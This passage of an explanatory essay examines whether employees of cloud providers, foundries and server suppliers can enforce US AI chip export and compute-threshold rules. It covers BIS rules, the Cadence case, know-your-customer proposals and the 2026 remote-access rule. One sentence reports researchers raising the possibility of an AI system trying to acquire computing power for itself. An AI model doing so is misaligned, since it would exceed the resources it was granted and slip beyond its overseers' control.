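# Can governments rely on cloud and chip-fab staff to enforce AI export and compute controls?

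## The rules and the people who carry them out

Export controls on artificial intelligence (AI) chips limit who may buy, receive or use the processors that train and run advanced AI systems. The United States has the most far-reaching controls. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues licences and penalises violations. The rules mainly target China, but they apply in many other countries because they cover American chips, and foreign chips made with American technology, wherever they go.

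BIS officers see few of the transactions as they happen. Company employees do most of the checking, such as the sales manager who takes an order, the engineer who accepts a chip design, the clerk who books a shipment, or the analyst who approves a cloud account. Under this arrangement, called delegated enforcement, the state makes the rule and private companies do the checking, refusing and reporting. How far a government can trust it depends on what these employees can know and do.

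### The path of a chip

An AI processor begins as a layout file. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD, which own no chip factories, design the circuit with specialised software from a few vendors. A sales manager at a software vendor can refuse to supply a forbidden customer. At the design company, a classification specialist decides which entry on the US control list applies (3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them). A wrong classification, whether mistaken or deliberate, tends to stay with the product because companies later in the supply chain rely on the same paperwork.

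The file then goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The largest is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Account managers there know who the customer claims to be, while engineers have the design and can estimate the size of the chip. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, its standing guidance to exporters, describes how to estimate the transistor count by multiplying the transistor density of the production process by the area of the die, the bare piece of silicon. If the estimate is below the legal limit, the foundry can be confident that the die's actual count is too. Either the account manager or the engineer can put the order on hold.

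The foundry sends the dies to a packaging house, known in the rules as an OSAT. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes OSATs as providing assembly, packaging and testing for other semiconductor businesses. Workers there connect each die to its memory, and a test engineer runs the finished part. The engineer can measure performance that the foundry could only estimate, and can stop the batch from leaving.

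Server makers mount the chips on boards and sell complete machines, often through distributors. An export-compliance officer screens the buyer, an order manager releases the goods, and a field engineer who installs them sees the room they are going into. BIS guidance lists warning signs that these staff can spot, including a buyer who declines routine installation or names a freight company as the final destination. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a chip subject to the US rules remains subject to them inside a foreign-made server.

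At the data centre, facilities managers know how much power and cooling the building has. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* advises suppliers and operators to check that power, cooling and floor space could support the number of chips a customer claims to be deploying. A shortfall suggests that some of the chips are going elsewhere.

The customer who rents the computing power never touches the hardware and may be on another continent. An account analyst at the cloud provider checks the customer's identity and ownership and can turn the customer away, and operations staff can cut off access later. Tang and Tran (2026) point out in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, that cloud providers already meter usage for billing and can in principle revoke access in real time.

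Each of these employees has only part of the relevant information. The foundry engineer knows the transistor count but has probably never heard of the eventual user, while the cloud analyst knows the renter's name but may not know who will receive the model that the renter trains. Some violations show up only when someone combines what two such employees know, and those two often work for different companies in different countries.

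### The rules since 2022

BIS issued its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. It later said that these rules and the following year's were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make advanced chips of military importance. When the 2022 controls came out, Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* predicted that enforcing them would take a great deal of the agency's resources, partly because they created two "foreign direct product" rules and expanded a third. These rules extend American jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology.

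A revision followed on 17 October 2023. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* reports two changes that matter for staff. BIS replaced its test of how fast chips exchange data with one based on performance density, which relates computing power to chip area. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, to catch resale through third parties. A salesperson with an order from one of those countries now had to ask questions that had previously concerned mainly orders from China.

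In January 2025, days before the Biden administration left office, BIS issued two more rules. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences worldwide and sorted countries into tiers, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The companion rule for foundries and packaging houses remained in place. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) says this rule is meant to protect national security and help these companies comply. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports as background to the rule that chips made by TSMC had reached Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, and that the case showed how shell companies and intermediary design firms could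 get round the restrictions.

BIS next relaxed its controls. A final rule in the Federal Register (2026), effective 15 January, moved applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The ceiling is a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The exporter must certify that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to American users, and an independent American laboratory must test the goods before export. The buyer must also screen its own customers to keep forbidden parties from using the chips remotely. This last condition delegates part of the checking to employees of Chinese buyers, in the country that the rules restrict. Tang and Tran judge the licence conditions difficult to audit once the chips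 are in China.

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule on remote access, effective three days later, that also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. The new rule requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre that gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total, according to National Law Review. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* cites a White House estimate that 26.9 million TPP equals roughly 1,700 advanced chips, so the new limit is about 760 chips.

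The rule's legal basis is unsettled. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) doubts that existing law supports every part of it, and notes that BIS had earlier advised that the service of providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations. It also notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that the agency needed the authority. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, but it has not become law.

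### Export rules and compute rules

The measures in that sequence control hardware and access to it. Compute rules, a separate group, impose duties based on how much computation is used to train a model. Some of these rules are law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must then notify the European Commission. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, sets publication and incident-reporting requirements for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

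American export law once also contained a threshold of this kind. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the AI Diffusion Rule controlled the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. That control ended with the rule. Licences for large training runs remain a proposal. In February 2026 Tang and Tran described usage thresholds for cloud customers as ideas still under discussion at BIS and in Congress. The November rule has since made one such threshold binding, though it counts capacity rather than the computation a customer performs.

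TPP measures a rate of computation and a training threshold measures a total, so the two kinds of rule catch different things. A cluster at exactly 12 million TPP, working with 8-bit numbers, performs at most 1.5 × 10^18 operations a second. At full speed it would take about 77 days to reach the European threshold and a little over two years to reach the Californian one, and real clusters run well below full speed. A customer could therefore stay under the export limit and still train a model that triggers duties in Europe, given most of a year. The two kinds of rule also depend on different people for evidence. A training threshold relies first on the developer to count its own operations, and if the developer rents its machines, the cloud provider's billing meter is the obvious independent record.

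Only the export rules have both penalties and a record of cases, and most of the evidence on how staff perform concerns those rules.

### What the law requires of an employee

Many of the export rules depend on what a person knows. The regulations define "knowledge" to include certainty, near-certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will come about. Investigators may infer that awareness from conscious disregard of known facts, so a salesperson who suspects the truth and decides not to ask can legally "know" it. The definition's wording has been in the regulations since 1996, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law school blog, and it resembles the test in American anti-bribery law.

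BIS turns the definition into a procedure. An employee first looks for red flags, meaning abnormal circumstances that suggest a forbidden user, use or destination, such as a customer who has little business background or offers cash for a very expensive item that buyers normally finance. If there are none, the company may generally rely on what the customer says and need not verify it. If there is one, the company must inquire and then reassess everything it has learned. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the company should refuse the sale or submit the matter to BIS and wait. BIS also warns companies not to "self-blind", for instance by instructing sales staff to keep customers from mentioning the end use. A company can be liable because of what a single employee knows.

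In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip-design software, pleaded guilty and settled with the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), for a combined $140 million, over exports to China's National University of Defense Technology. The university had been on the Entity List, the BIS register of organisations that may receive American technology only under licence, since February 2015. Cadence continued selling to a customer called Central South CAD Center, which was an alias for the university.

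The evidence was spread across the company, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025). Sales staff in China treated the customer as a key account and emailed its people at university addresses. Technical staff installed hardware on university premises. Finance staff noticed that the customer had no internet presence and no discernible credit history. In-house legal staff wrote that the customer and a second front company were "related with respect to all these transactions".

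Cadence employed one export control officer during the period. The government did not allege that the company's compliance function knew any of this, and it did not have to, because American law lets a court combine what different employees know and attribute the total to the company, though it does not allow the same for intent. Cadence had asked the customer for a written assurance in January 2019, but this did not reduce the penalty. The case seems to show that a firm's employees can have plenty of signs that a customer is forbidden, and the firm can still fail to act on them because nobody has the job of collecting them.

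BIS pushes the standard further with the remote-access rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and WilmerHale read the rule as presuming that, when a foreign data centre cannot or will not say enough about its customers, the supplier knows of a violation. National Law Review and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describe the missing information as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve. The difference may be small in practice, because on either reading a supplier that ships without an answer does so at its own risk.

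BIS can also impose a licence requirement that doesn't depend on what a company already knows. It does this by sending the company an "is informed" letter, which can require a licence for specified items, customers or destinations even where no published rule does. The remote-access rule gives BIS a new power of this kind, which it may use by writing to individual companies or by amending the regulations. After such a letter, compliance staff no longer have to detect the risk themselves, but they do have to make sure that the instruction reaches everyone who takes orders.

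Prison requires wilfulness. Under the U.S. Code, a person who wilfully violates the rules, or wilfully attempts, conspires to commit, or aids and abets a violation, faces up to 20 years and a fine of up to $1 million. Civil penalties do not require wilfulness. If an item needs a licence for its destination, shipping it without one is a violation even when everybody involved acted in good faith. For controls that depend on end use, the government has to show knowledge, in the broad sense above. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exporter Penalized for Shipments to Restricted Chinese Entity* reports a civil penalty that arose from a data-entry error that kept a listed packaging company out of the exporter's screening system.

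BIS's *Penalties* lists a civil maximum of $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The dollar figure did not rise in 2026, because a government shutdown left a gap in the inflation data used for the annual adjustment, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*. BIS can also bar violators from taking part in exports. Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* reports that David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, has called the current fines insufficient, even while announcing a $252 million settlement at the statutory maximum with Applied Materials, which makes chip-production equipment.

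The law allows BIS to fine individuals, but in the Cadence and Applied Materials cases the companies paid. An employee who is careless rather than wilful therefore has less to fear from the government than from their employer, who decides what to punish.

### Why governments delegate, and when it can work

BIS calls industry a "front line of defense", and the practical case for relying on it is strong. Companies hold the purchase orders, design files and usage logs. Their engineers work every day in Taiwanese foundries and Malaysian data centres that a government officer would need permission, and often a foreign government's consent, to enter. They also have the expertise to tell whether a layout file describes a phone processor or an AI accelerator. Company compliance officers can stop a chip before it ships, when prosecutors are usually not yet involved.

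CSIS observes that the January 2025 rules made fabs the primary collectors of information on their own customers, and that BIS relies heavily on self-reporting, which it is doubtful BIS can check. An agency that cannot watch every transaction has little choice but to delegate, though it has some say in what it delegates, to whom, and under what penalty.

The general theory comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman. His 1986 article *Gatekeepers* considered when the law should make private parties liable for failing to prevent other people's wrongdoing, as it sometimes does with the accountants and lawyers whose cooperation a company needs to sell securities. A gatekeeper in his sense is someone who can disrupt misconduct by withholding cooperation. He set four conditions for imposing liability:

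- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers themselves do not deter it.
- Private incentives to keep the gate are missing or too weak.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
- Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Chip controls meet the opening pair without much difficulty. A buyer in Shenzhen is largely beyond the reach of an American court, and a seller earns money from the sale that the rule forbids. So there is a reason to conscript gatekeepers. Whether conscription works depends on reliability and on the cost of detection, and both come down to the people who do the job. Taken apart, those requirements yield four conditions for enforcement through company staff, which can serve as the premises of an argument:

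1. Staff can see that a transaction is forbidden.
2. Staff who see it want to stop it.
3. Staff who want to stop it have the power to do so.
4. The government can tell whether they did.

If all four hold, a government can rely on company staff to enforce its controls. Each premise faces an obvious objection.

A critic can object that staff often cannot see violations, because a competent smuggler looks like an ordinary customer. Exporters generally cannot see whether their customer passes the chips on, as CSIS notes. Checks made at the time of the order cannot reveal a resale six months later. The red-flag procedure only partly answers this objection, because it works on careless deception, the kind found in the Cadence evidence.

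An employee who refuses an order usually works for the company that loses the revenue, and sometimes loses a commission too, which weakens the motive to refuse. Penalties are meant to outweigh these losses, but they do so only to the extent that the employee expects violations to be discovered and is personally affected when the company is fined.

It is doubtful that staff have the power to stop a prohibited sale, for two reasons. First, the employee who notices a problem is often junior to the one who approves the sale. Second, the buyer may simply go to another firm. If one server distributor declines and another accepts, the first has complied with the law, but the buyer still gets the chips. Kraakman's reference to market alternatives covers this case. The problem is harder for servers, which many firms sell, than for leading-edge chips, which few foundries can make.

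The fourth premise is hard to verify because success and failure can look alike from outside. A forbidden sale leaves little trace whether staff prevented it or nobody noticed it. Company reports alone cannot settle the matter, since the companies are reporting on their own performance.

Staff stop a violation only if the first three conditions all hold, so modest gaps in each can let many violations through. Suppose, for illustration, that staff recognise 70 per cent of violations, want to stop 90 per cent of those they recognise, and have the power to stop 80 per cent of those. They then stop 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about half, of all violations. A second checkpoint of the same quality would raise the total to about three quarters if its errors were independent of the first's. They seldom are, because a false end-user statement that deceived the chip seller goes on to the server maker and the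 data centre, and can deceive them for the same reasons. The fourth condition stops nothing by itself but supports the others over time, because a penalty for failing to recognise or stop violations deters staff only if such failures are discovered.

### What "enforceable" means

No export control stops everything, so every existing rule would fail a test that required it to. CSIS compares the controls to speed bumps rather than walls. Enforceability is therefore better treated as a matter of degree, with two measures.

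The main measure of a rule's effectiveness is the share of controlled computing power that it keeps from forbidden users. If they would have obtained D without the rule and obtain L despite it, this share is 1 − L/D. The other measure is the cost and delay imposed on those who still get through. For example, a group that wanted 10,000 chips and got only 1,000 has lost 90 per cent of the volume, and it may also have paid twice the market price for those 1,000 and received them half a year late.

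Neither quantity is easy to observe. D is a guess about what would happen without the rule, and L consists of transactions that the participants hide. Governments can also change the result by changing what they forbid. Researchers cited by Tang and Tran estimate that the licensing policy of January 2026 would let Chinese entities buy just under a million H200s. A chip sold under licence is no longer a leak, but its computing power still ends up in China. Buyers also switch routes. The same memo warns that tighter limits on cloud access could push some customers towards buying or smuggling hardware, so a fall in forbidden cloud rentals may not mean a fall in L.

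How much leakage is acceptable depends on the purpose of the rule, and Tang and Tran find that American policy has never settled how to measure success. A leak of 10 per cent hardly matters if the aim is to keep China's total computing power well below that of the United States, but it might supply all the chips a laboratory needs if the aim is to prevent that laboratory from carrying out a particular training run.

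## What cloud staff can see and stop

A cloud provider keeps its chips and rents out time on them, so it can measure how much each customer uses and cut off access at any moment, whereas a company that has shipped a chip cannot take it back if the buyer turns out to have lied. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argued from this difference that governments can control rented computing power more precisely than they can control chips. They proposed that the United States require large providers to adopt the know-your-customer checks that banks use. Providers would identify each large customer, look for fraud, keep records, and report customers who match a high-risk profile specified by the government. These duties would apply above a threshold of total computing operations, which officials would revise as training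 methods improve. At the time, American cloud providers did not have to verify customers' identities before renting out advanced chips.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, sorted what a provider could do for a regulator into four roles. A securer protects models and data from theft, and the data centre from attack. A record keeper stores high-level information about how much computing power each customer uses. A verifier checks customers' identities and some properties of the work they run, and an enforcer restricts or withdraws access when a customer breaks the rules. They point out that other industries already do similar work. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse boarding, and banks keep records to help stop money laundering. The proposal covers services that let customers use the hardware as they like. It leaves out companies that sell access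 to a finished model, so it would not cover a firm whose engineers only send questions to an American chatbot.

How well a provider can fill these roles depends on what its employees learn in the ordinary course of their work.

### Accounts, owners and machines

A small customer can open a cloud account with an email address and a payment card, perhaps without any employee ever looking at it. An order for several thousand advanced chips normally goes through a salesperson, a negotiated contract and a credit check, so the provider's staff know the company's name, address and bank, and have a contact there. There are few such customers. Heim and colleagues aim their measures at those whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and an analyst could look into each one.

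The salesperson may still not learn who will use the chips. When a reseller buys capacity in bulk and rents it out, the original provider's records list only the reseller and the total it bought. An AI developer can also be the company it claims to be and still be training a model for somebody else. Egan and Heim raise the possibility that an AI system might try to acquire computing power for itself, and they want the checks to confirm that a legal entity is behind each customer.

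Next, an account analyst checks the customer's identity and ownership. Identity is easier to check, since the analyst can usually confirm from a company register within minutes that a Singaporean firm exists and who its directors are. Ownership can run through several holding companies, some in places that do not publish shareholders' names. It can also end in a nominee, who holds shares for someone else, and then the analyst may reach the wrong conclusion even if every document is genuine. The analyst cannot summon witnesses or inspect bank accounts, but can compare the order with the business. A six-month-old firm with two employees and no product has no obvious need for 8,000 processors. If the customer's explanation is weak, refusing costs the provider least at this stage, because it has not yet reserved any hardware or earned any money.

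Once a customer signs the contract, a capacity planner assigns the machines, and so knows the type and number of chips, the building they are in and the network that connects them. Thousands of chips on one fast internal network suggest that the customer is training a large model, while small groups in several regions are more likely to be answering users' requests. Some large customers rent whole servers without the provider's management software. This isn't suspicious in itself, since they may want speed or confidentiality, but it leaves the provider with fewer measurements. Staff still know how many machines the customer has, how much electricity they draw and how much traffic enters and leaves the building.

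### What a bill reveals

Cloud providers charge for AI chips by the chip-hour. Egan and Heim chose total operations as their threshold because a provider can easily convert one into the other:

operations = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the peak that the chips actually achieve. It is well below 100 per cent, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Suppose a customer rents 8,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip has a peak of 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and 40 per cent is a reasonable guess at utilisation in a large training run. The result is

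8,000 × 7,776,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

The bill shows the number of chips and the time, which come to 17.28 million chip-hours, and the manufacturer publishes the chip's peak speed. Only the utilisation is uncertain. The total is 1.8 × 10^25 operations at 30 per cent utilisation and 3.1 × 10^25 at 50 per cent, both well above the European Union's threshold of 10^25. So an analyst in the billing department could tell, without opening any of the customer's files, that the customer had enough computing power to cross the threshold. If all the chips were working on one model, they would have crossed it around day 37.

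The estimate is only an upper limit on the size of a training run. The actual run may have been much smaller, because chip-hours include failed experiments and the running of finished models. The limit also depends on numerical precision, because an H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. At full speed, the chips in the example could perform at most 6.2 × 10^25 operations with 16-bit numbers and 1.2 × 10^26 with 8-bit ones, and California's threshold of 10^26 falls between them. The bill alone therefore cannot quite prove that the customer stayed below the threshold, although no real run comes close to full speed.

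The problem is larger when a customer uses several providers. If four providers each supply 2,000 chips for the same 90 days, each supplies enough for about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European threshold, while the customer's total is two and a half times the threshold. This can happen even when every bill is accurate and no employee makes a mistake. Splitting a single training run this way slows it down, because connections between distant buildings are far slower than those inside one, but a customer that trains several models or moves its work from one provider to another avoids much of this delay.

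Egan and Heim said that a threshold would need cooperation among providers, and with the government, to limit evasion. Because competitors that exchange customer information may worry about antitrust law, Egan and Heim also asked the government to publish guidance on what providers may share. Alternatively, each provider could report to one government office, which would add up the totals. That office would still have to recognise that four accounts in four company names belong to the same customer, which is difficult when the owners are hidden.

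### Monitoring and switching off

Operations staff monitor the machines for faults, and the same measurements give some indication of what the machines are being used for. Training tends to keep thousands of chips busy at a steady rate for weeks, while demand from users rises and falls over the day. Heim and colleagues judged that providers could probably develop tools to recognise the training of a frontier model from billing and basic technical data. Providers had yet to develop these tools, and Heim and colleagues list making them robust to deliberate disguise among the unsolved problems.

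Encryption hides a customer's code and data from staff, but not chip-hours or electricity use. An operations engineer may therefore be fairly sure that a customer is training a large model but not know whether it will summarise contracts or guide missiles. Heim and colleagues say that a provider cannot currently establish which data a model learned from, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data, though confidential computing might one day let customers prove such things without giving that access.

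Suspending the service is technically the simplest step, and the obstacles are commercial. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the customer with 8,000 H100s pays $384,000 a day, and a provider that cuts off an honest customer may breach its contract. An engineer on the night shift is unlikely to make that decision alone. A legal duty to suspend would help by giving staff a reason that their managers and the customer's lawyers have to take seriously.

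Suspension also has to come early. If a customer has saved copies of its partly trained model elsewhere, a provider that suspends it on day 80 of a 90-day run denies it only the last 10 days of computing.

All of this assumes the provider and the AI developer are separate companies, but some leading developers run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with one provider. Heim and colleagues want such a company's internal use to be treated like any other customer's, so that nobody can avoid the checks by calling the work internal. The staff verifying and enforcing the rules would then be checking their own colleagues and depend on the same managers for promotion.

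### The remote-access rule

Until November 2026, American export law mostly regulated who could buy advanced chips, not who could rent them. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), suppliers needed a licence to ship chips to about 40 countries, or to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another restricted country, wherever the company itself was. A Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not freely buy the chips, but it could rent them from a local data centre.

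BIS had taken a partial step in May 2025 with a policy statement that, according to Mondaq, treated supplying a cloud provider to train models for Chinese companies as a red flag for two forbidden uses, weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. An employee who knew of such an arrangement had a reason to inquire, but ordinary commercial training was still allowed. As late as 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) told bona fide data-centre operators that they did not have to stop existing operations that otherwise complied with the regulations.

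The new rule followed less than six months later. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP to a restricted company. A company renting from the centre is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

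An H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824, so the limit is 758 chips. The customer with 8,000 H100s has more than ten times that many. The limit counts capacity and not time, so a restricted company would exceed it by renting 8,000 chips for one day but not by renting 700 chips for three years. At 40 per cent utilisation, those 700 chips would perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in three years, slightly more than the 8,000 do in 90 days. A three-year training run would be out of date before it finished, but a company could use the same capacity to train a series of smaller models.

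Capacity in one data centre or in linked ones is counted together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says linked sites include those that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. It is less clear whether the count is for each restricted company or for all of them together, since Katten refers to computing power for "a" restricted company and Jones Day to access for "entities". For an operator with ten Chinese customers who rent 200 chips each, the count could be 200 or 2,000.

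According to Jones Day, the rule also applies when the rented chips are used to train or supply models that go to restricted companies. Even if a customer has Australian owners, Australian directors and an Australian bank, an analyst at a data centre in Johor may still need to know whom that customer is training a model for. The provider's billing and technical data do not contain that information.

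According to National Law Review, a supplier that wants to show it lacked "knowledge", which the law defines broadly, must obtain and keep records of the data centre's checks on its own customers. These checks should cover any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in restricted countries. The licence test depends only on headquarters, so the records should include a minority Chinese shareholder even if no licence is needed. Katten warns that if the data centre refuses to provide the information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use.

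A foreign data centre operator must itself get a licence if it begins renting capacity above the limit to a restricted company, even if it installed the chips long before. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn recipients of this rule. Operators that were already providing such access have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to comply.

BIS decides cloud providers' applications to rent out chips case by case, a softer standard than it applies when the same customers buy chips abroad. For those purchases, the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) set a presumption of denial for end users outside China whose headquarters or parent company is in China. BIS is therefore more likely to stop a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary from buying chips than to stop a cloud provider from renting them to it. There is some logic in this, because the provider can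 still switch the chips off.

Under a separate requirement, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the American government sees an elevated risk of diversion. Staff can apply this requirement much more easily than the data-centre test, because the shipping address shows the country. Customers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt as long as BIS receives monthly reports that name the parties and their parents and state the product, quantity, TPP and date. When BIS reviews a licence application for one of the five countries, it considers how effective that country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement.

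The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos based on people's past behaviour. Anyone relying on the exemption must file a notice with BIS. The exemption is hard for a provider's staff to verify because it depends on what a model is for. A customer could use 5,000 chips for recommendations in the morning and for something else at night, and unless the pattern of use changed visibly, staff would have to rely on the customer's word.

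The work therefore falls to employees of several companies:

| Employee | What they need to know | Main source of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Export-compliance officer at the chip or server supplier | Whether the data centre will give a restricted company more than 12 million TPP | The data centre's records of its customer checks |
| Account analyst at the foreign data centre | Who owns or controls each customer, and whom the customer trains models for | Company registers and the customer's own statements |
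| Capacity planner at the foreign data centre | How much TPP each restricted company can use across linked sites, and when that changes | Allocation records |
| Order manager for shipments to the five countries | Whether the buyer has an American parent, and what the monthly report must contain | The order and the buyer's ownership documents |

The capacity planner is in the strongest position, because the provider keeps the allocation records itself and a customer cannot falsify them. The supplier's compliance officer is in the weakest position, facing the American penalty but relying on records made at another company, often in another country, by people whose employer wants the chips. A complete file shows that the data centre asked its customers who owned them, but not that they answered truthfully.

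### What became of the earlier proposals

The November rule puts part of Egan and Heim's scheme into law. Foreign data centres now have a strong reason to find out who owns their large customers, and BIS chose to require a licence above a threshold rather than impose the blanket ban that Egan and Heim advised against. But they suggested restricting large-scale access for companies on the Entity List, while the rule covers every company from the restricted countries. The rule also sets its threshold by capacity, not by operations as they proposed. They wanted providers to report high-risk customers to the government, but under the rule the data centre's records go first to its chip supplier.

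Of the four roles Heim and colleagues describe, verification has advanced the most, at least for ownership. The rule also makes operators limited enforcers, because an operator that cannot get a licence must keep the restricted customer below the limit. It does not require operators to act against a customer from an unrestricted country who trains a dangerous model. The securer role has weakened. Mondaq reports that the AI Diffusion Rule would have attached security conditions to special authorisations for data centres, but the November rule abolished those authorisations.

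Record keeping nearly became a general duty for cloud providers. In January 2024 BIS proposed that American providers, and foreign resellers of their services, identify their foreign customers. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models capable of assisting cyberattacks. Heim and colleagues welcomed the proposal as a beginning and wanted to extend it to American customers who use frontier-scale computing power. The reporting duty rested on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identification duty also rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, so BIS could still finalize that part, but it appears to have remained a proposal. In California, the governor vetoed a 2024 bill, SB 1047, that would have required operators of large computing clusters to check their customers.

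The unfinished 2024 proposal matters because the November rule seems to leave a gap inside the United States. BIS, as quoted by Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, describes the licence requirement as covering shipments to "overseas data centers". When an American supplier sells chips to a data centre in Virginia, nothing is exported, even if a Chinese company later rents them. The proposal would have required the provider in Virginia to identify that customer.

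Congress could close the gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote use of a chip in the same way as an export. After the House vote in January, Li wrote in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (2026) that American controls on AI were no longer limited by geography, but this was premature because the Senate had not passed the bill. By March, the law firm Latham & Watkins was already discussing the act's consequences for companies in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). When BIS issued its own rule in November, WilmerHale still described the act as "proposed". The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

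The delay matters to staff because, until it ends, the November rule rests on legal authority that WilmerHale questions. An analyst who turns away a large customer and the manager who approves the loss of revenue both need to be confident that the rule will survive a challenge.

### Cost, privacy and customers who leave

Providers' objection that customer checks are expensive is not very convincing for the largest customers. At $2 per chip-hour, the 8,000-chip order is worth about $35 million, so a $50,000 investigation would add less than 0.2 per cent. For an order of 758 chips over the same 90 days, worth about $3.3 million, it would add 1.5 per cent. The risk of losing business is a stronger objection. A legitimate customer may dislike the questions or be unable to document its owners, and a small data centre without a compliance department has to build one before it can sell to large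 customers. Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition because the measures would reach only providers that can support very large workloads, but a 758-chip limit would also cover providers much smaller than the biggest cloud companies.

Egan and Heim respond to privacy concerns by arguing that a provider already knows how much computing power each customer uses, so a scheme based on usage requires no new intrusion. This is a good answer for chip-hours, but the November rule depends on other information. It gives a data centre a reason to ask a developer for the names of the clients it trains models for, which the developer may regard as a trade secret. The data centre then has to satisfy a chip supplier that may also sell to its competitors. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that oversight could make it harder for American providers to win foreign customers, including public bodies.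 A European ministry, for example, may not want an American company to keep records for an American regulator about the ministry's work.

The objection that customers will leave has changed since 2023. Egan and Heim warned that a blanket ban on cloud access would cost American providers market share while China built its own capacity or found access elsewhere. Heim and colleagues likewise thought their scheme would succeed only if many countries adopted it, since AI work would otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. The November rule partly answers this objection by applying to the chips themselves. A Chinese customer that leaves an American cloud provider in Singapore for a local one faces the same limit if the local provider uses chips subject to American rules.

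The customer can still move to a provider that uses Chinese chips. BIS tried to discourage this in May 2025 with guidance, reported by Mondaq, that using Huawei's Ascend chips risks violating American export rules. That warning matters much less to a company that has already lost access to American technology than to one that still needs it. For customers who stay with American chips, the limit works only as well as the local provider's account analyst enforces it, and local law may not require any of these checks.

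## What fab and packaging staff can see and stop

Cloud staff tend to know more about who a customer is than about what the customer computes. The reverse is closer to true at a foundry, which needs a chip's complete layout to make it. Foundry engineers work on that file for months before any finished wafers ship.

### What an order tells the foundry

The layout file describes every layer of the chip, so the staff who prepare it for manufacture know the exact size of the die. They also know the production process, because the customer has to design for a particular one, and the order book shows how many wafers the customer wants. An experienced engineer can often recognise the larger blocks in a layout. Thousands of identical arithmetic units suggest an AI accelerator. So do wide connections along the edge of the die for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which a phone processor doesn't need. HBM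 consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor that supply it with data.

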